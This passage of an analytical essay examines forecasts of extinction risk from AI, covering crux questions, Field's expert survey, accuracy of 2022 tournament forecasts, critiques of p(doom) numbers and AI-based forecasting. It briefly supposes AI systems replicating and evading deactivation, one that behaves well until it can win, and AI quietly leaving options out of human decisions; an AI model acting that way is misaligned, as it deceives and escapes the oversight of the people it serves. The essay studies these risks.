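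The crux that did most to bring the sides together was a real version of Alice's question. It asks whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled setting. Take Blake, a skeptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%. Yael would go to 30.5% after a yes and 19.4% after a no, while Blake would stay at about 0.2% either way. The institute combined their forecasts into a 22.2% chance of a yes, so the expected gap between them is:

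0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The gap is now 22.7 points, so the answer should close about 1 point of it, or 4.6%. The institute reports 1.22 points and 5.35%, apparently because it calculated the percentage on the logarithmic scale and then applied it to the ordinary gap. Either way, the best question anybody found would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place. Even this small narrowing depends on giving some weight to Blake's doubt that AI will have these abilities. By Yael's own probabilities, she should expect her estimate to stay at 22.9% on average.

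Other cruxes showed how little the groups trusted each other's judgment. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, will have halved their own estimates. If they have, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 will put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more.

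People may not know how future events would change their estimates, though. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said the risk would be 37% if AI caused two deadly disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. After about an hour, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting estimate.

#### Conditional trees

The institute also developed a way to find better cruxes through interviews. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, then named a plausible event that would change that estimate a lot. Later questions could assume that an earlier event had happened, so the answers branched like a tree. The researchers turned the events into 75 forecasting questions, and eight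 superforecasters rated how informative the questions were.

The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten of the popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. The comparison favors the new questions, since forecasting websites don't choose popular questions for how informative they are about extinction. The panel was also small, with eight raters.

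The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and people responding ineffectively, provided 6.3% of the information that knowing the outcome in advance would. The second, at 3.6%, is more relevant to gradual pathways. It was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do something like stop at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election, or freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. The specialists found this question informative too. So evidence that AI had taken away people's rights would make even skeptical forecasters noticeably more worried about extinction. But only an abrupt loss of rights would meet these thresholds. If everyone kept voting while politicians came to rely on AI for every decision, the answer would still be no.

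### Knowledge, exposure and selection

A common explanation for skepticism about AI risk is that skeptics haven't encountered the arguments for it. Field (2025) tested this by surveying AI researchers and engineers for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their familiarity with several ideas from AI safety and their agreement with statements about risk.

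Many respondents didn't know basic AI safety terms. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract incorrectly states that only 21% had heard of it.) Respondents who knew these ideas tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

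Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field also had participants read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary magazine article about AI. None of the warnings had a clear effect on opinions. A short passage is a weak test of exposure, but the institute's skeptics barely changed their views after 80 hours of it.

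However, the skeptics in that project had already spent months in the tournament and still put the probability of extinction below 1%, so the institute had in effect picked people whom the arguments had failed to convince. Lack of exposure to the arguments can't explain why well-informed skeptics give low estimates, though it could still explain why some people who have never thought about the subject do.

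Technical knowledge doesn't separate the two sides neatly either. Two of the 11 skeptics were domain experts, and several concerned participants had strong public forecasting records. In Field's survey, the most worried people knew slightly less than others about standard machine learning.

Selection probably explains more. People who think AI could kill everyone have more reason to work on AI safety than people who think the idea is silly. In Field's survey, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27. The percentages Field gives for each occupation imply that the survey included only about eight safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that funded it. A few people who both know the vocabulary and worry a lot could produce much of the weak correlation between the two, even if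 learning the vocabulary never changed anyone's mind. Selection may also have shaped the institute's concerned group, which came partly through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community.

Superforecasters, by contrast, earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolve within about two years, where assuming that little will change is often accurate. That habit may mislead them if AI changes the world as fast as the concerned group expects, but otherwise it may help them.

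Opinions may cluster by profession because people choose fields that fit the views they already hold. This wouldn't show which profession is right, because people who find good evidence of a danger also tend to work on it. Surveying students before they choose a field, and again several years later, would show whether safety researchers were worried from the start or became worried as they learned more.

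One of Field's respondents disagreed with both sides about what the danger is. This person said the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Most of the institute's 2030 cruxes were about dangerous abilities, disasters, regulation and changes of expert opinion, so nearly all of them could resolve reassuringly without giving someone with this view much reason to worry less.

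## Can the estimates be checked, and should policy rest on them?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction by 2100. But many of the people who made such forecasts in the 2022 tournament also made shorter-term ones, and some of those can now be scored. If either the worried or the unworried forecasters had been more accurate on them, outsiders would have a reason to trust that group more.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

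By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 forecasts that the organizers had asked for had known outcomes. They covered AI, climate technology, and biological and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of its September 2025 accuracy report, gives the probabilities that participants had put on the AI results that actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
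|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The same advances in AI produced all four results, so anyone who underestimated one would probably underestimate the rest. Treating the results as independent therefore exaggerates how badly both groups did. It would give the whole set a probability of 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 based on the experts'.

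Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress, though. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, according to Astral Codex Ten, and it has since done so.

The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

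In both groups, the typical forecaster was no more accurate than a simple prediction that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which made a prediction of no change hard to beat. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than predicting that trends would continue.

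Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. The best forecasters were not clearly more or less worried about extinction than the worst. With only 38 questions, many of them related, the institute could easily have missed a weak relationship, but the results do not support anyone's claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress is a reason to raise their 0.38% estimate of extinction from AI, but perhaps not by much. Their estimate rose only to about 1% when they assumed that transformative AI would exist by 2070.

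More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

### The case against the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that even a better record on questions like these wouldn't justify a probability of extinction. They reissued the essay in October 2026, when p(doom) was getting more political attention than ever. They object to governments restricting what people may do because of a number that nobody can justify to the people the restrictions hurt, such as companies that rely on freely downloadable AI models. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises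 LEAP.

They say a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic by counting similar past events, calculating from a reliable model, or pointing to a good track record. They argue that all three methods fail for existential risk from AI.

#### No reference class

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class takes judgment, but for car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI risk, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether somebody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

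They accept that this is a matter of degree. No country had left the euro by 2015, but Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations or withdrawals from other international agreements. AI catastrophe is further from any precedent. In the institute's adversarial collaboration, the two sides started from different precedents, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The lack of close precedents is therefore a good reason to doubt precise figures, but not high ones in particular, because it doesn't support 0.01% any more than it supports 10%.

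#### No validated model

Asteroid impacts are an existential risk that scientists can model reliably. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often much larger ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. For AI, the main unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it, and nobody has a tested equation for either.

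Carlsmith's six premises are a kind of model, and they meet one of the essay's requests, that forecasters explain how they got their numbers. Readers who disagree with his estimate can identify which premise they reject. But the probabilities he assigns to the premises are still judgments, and multiplying them doesn't make them any better founded.

One of the essay's readers pointed out that AI has no obvious "do nothing" case to measure a policy against. An asteroid estimate can leave out human action and still make sense, but AI exists only because people build it, and companies work on making it controllable as part of making it useful. Researchers can partly get around this by describing two policies and asking about each, as Saeri and colleagues did.

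#### No way to score forecasts of rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record is also weak evidence here, because ordinary scoring rules hardly penalize exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who each predict a separate set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Both know every true probability, but one never reports less than 1%. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

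The number is so large because the cautious forecaster is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Averaged over all events, the extra penalty is:

0.01³ ÷ 3 ≈ 0.0000003

Luck changes the score on a single question by several hundred thousand times as much.

A test designed for the purpose would need far fewer questions, however. Suppose the organizers find 300 unrelated events that one forecaster puts at 1% and another at one in a million. If the first forecaster is right, the chance that none of the 300 happens is:

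0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If none of the 300 events happens, the forecaster who gave them higher probabilities is probably exaggerating. Telling one in 100,000 from one in a million this way would take about 300,000 events, so the method works only for the larger of these small probabilities. Even a forecaster who accurately estimates the chances of unlikely floods and coups may be wrong about AI.

In their view, reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters to predict each other's estimates, doesn't help much either. The 2022 medians are now public, so forecasters have an obvious number to copy.

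#### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are inflated. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also inflate estimates. Some forecasting websites use the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to estimate high.

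The argument about selection is plausible. The argument about scoring is weaker, because a proper scoring rule rewards an unsure forecaster for reporting the mean of the probabilities they consider possible. The mean is often higher than the median, but it is the right figure for most decisions. In the 2022 results, both groups also erred in the other direction by underestimating AI progress. The essay recommends forecasting AI milestones instead of extinction, but the tournament's forecasters did badly on AI milestones.

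### Whether policy needs a number

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a similar conclusion from the spread of the estimates, writing in her book *Prophecy* that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless" (quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, 2026). But she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than a group that put the chance of a catastrophe by 2200 at 30.5%, a comparison that someone completely clueless couldn't make.

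Carlsmith defends rough numbers because he thinks the usual alternative, vague words, is worse. Two people can agree that there is a "serious risk" without discovering that one means 1% and the other 40%. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, adds that numbers let people track who has been right about AI progress.

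Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people misread the numbers too. Their example is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. The example arguably supports Carlsmith, because if Khan had said only that she was an optimist, listeners would not have known that she put the risk as high as 15%.

A government also can't avoid the question by refusing to estimate. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $50 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster. It pays for itself if that chance is above 1%:

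0.5 × 1% × $10 trillion = $50 billion

A government that rejects the restriction because of its cost is acting as if the chance were below 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, because it limits people's freedom. They also warn that if extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, even a minute probability can justify almost anything. They favor policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible for measures that impose little burden, such as making developers report serious incidents, which need no precise estimate. It is less useful for judging measures that impose a heavy burden. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The same reader suggested that policies should also have to work if the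 risk is high.

### Learning from smaller disasters

Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check, because some of those disasters will happen. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models forecast several levels of harm, some far below a global catastrophe. One level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. LEAP's human panelists had already forecast a still smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

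AIRO uses four leading models, which at launch were two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Each one searches the web, reads sources, and gives its probabilities with a short explanation, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes. The process repeats every week, and the headline figure is the median of the four. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the figures for 10 September, along with answers that LEAP's experts gave to similar questions in May and June:

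| Period | AI catastrophe (AIRO) | AI catastrophe (experts) | Any catastrophe (AIRO) | Any catastrophe (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

A catastrophe here again means the death of at least 10% of people. The models' median estimate of the chance that AI causes one by 2050 is about three times the experts', but individual models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The median can also move quickly because there are only four models. Less than two weeks after the launch, Harford reported a figure below 5%.

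If AI incidents turned out to follow a regular pattern, we might be able to estimate the chance of large ones from the record of small ones, as with asteroids. Suppose an AI incident that kills at least 1,000 people happens once a decade. A death toll of 800 million is 800,000 times larger, or about 5.9 tenfold increases. If incidents become four times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, the yearly chance of one that kills at least 800 million people is about 1 in 36,000. If they become ten times rarer, the chance is 1 in 8 million. A few years of data on small incidents might not be enough to distinguish these two patterns.

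A more basic problem, titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, is that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that people worry about. A system that behaves well until it can win would also cause no small disasters beforehand. Smaller harms are therefore more useful for judging the forecasters than for judging the danger. If AIRO's models are badly wrong about $220 billion disasters, we have little reason to trust them about larger ones.

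### How good AI forecasters are

On ordinary questions, AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several models became statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that test, which the institute runs. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

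Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new models with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is fair. The Metaculus Cup is better evidence on this point because people and AI systems competed at the same time, although luck matters a lot in a single contest. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest deadlines.

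Some of the models' forecasting skill may come from copying existing forecasts. *The copier line*, an August 2026 analysis of more than 400,000 ForecastBench forecasts, found that no entrant reliably beat the market price it had been given. No such price exists for human extinction, but AIRO's models can find human estimates online, and Kauk's study suggests that models tend to repeat them.

AI forecasters also do much of their best work by finding how often similar events have happened in the past, known as historical base rates. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies calls this kind of thorough research the AI forecasters' main advantage. It helps least when there is no good set of similar past events to draw on.

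Policymakers mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a catastrophe is if a law passes. When the institute tested AI models in about 2025, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and think the models still trail top superforecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. If governments pass strict AI laws only after a frightening accident, catastrophe could be more likely in worlds with those laws even if the laws reduce the risk. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation. Researchers can't replay a real country's history, but in the game they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

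Skill at long-range forecasting is almost entirely untested. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two AI systems estimated the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the US will halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. The agreement suggests that the AI systems reason much as a good human forecaster does, but nobody will know before 2040 whether any of the forecasts was right. One proposed test would remove all information about recent events from a model and then have it predict them.

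### Checking a gradual estimate

Gradual pathways depend heavily on politics, economics and culture, which even people with a good record on AI have predicted poorly. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, cites *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that Kokotajlo published in 2021. Most of the technical predictions held up, including that chatbots would develop into agents, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't.

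A gradual loss, however, should leave more to measure than a sudden one. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament have already predicted labor force participation in rich countries in 2030, and Narayanan and Kapoor would like more forecasts of changes in the labor market and of military spending on AI. Boudreaux wants to track how often people override AI recommendations, and he also suggested to RAND tracking whether an AI system has authority over one task or many. He cares more about the trend than about the level in any one year.

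An override rate can fall because the AI system has improved or because staff have become worse at catching its errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a year to a benefits office. At first 100 are wrong, and staff override 80 of them. Five years later only 20 are wrong, and staff override four. The override rate has fallen from 8% to 0.4%, a factor of 20. A factor of five comes from the system making fewer errors, and a factor of four comes from staff catching a fifth of the errors instead of four-fifths. The office could tell the two causes apart by slipping in a few recommendations it knows to be wrong and checking how many staff catch.

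That wouldn't detect agenda control, in which AI leaves out options before anyone sees them. An office could check for it by having some staff draw up their own list of options before they see the AI's, then comparing the two. This works only as long as the office still has people who can draw up such a list.

The next difficulty is working out what a change in an indicator means for the risk. Karger and colleagues call good stand-ins for long-run outcomes "elusive", and gradual loss shows why. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of permanent gradual disempowerment. She thinks there is a 60% chance that wages will fall below 40% of national income by 2035 if the world is heading that way, and a 30% chance if it isn't. If wages do fall that far, her estimate should become:

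(0.1 × 60%) ÷ (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 30%) ≈ 18%

If they don't, it should fall to about 6%. Statistics offices can measure wages, but the 60% and 30% are her own guesses. Someone who put both at 50% would learn nothing from the result.

No indicator has a known value at which gradual loss of control becomes permanent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes this loss as a series of steps from the first hazard to the final harm. Researchers could choose an indicator for each step, but they would still have to decide which step people can't reverse.

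Institutions could test part of this by running drills without AI, as companies practice restoring their data from backups. A hospital that runs safely for a week with its AI systems switched off has shown that its staff still have the skills, but not that it could manage without the systems permanently while other hospitals kept theirs.
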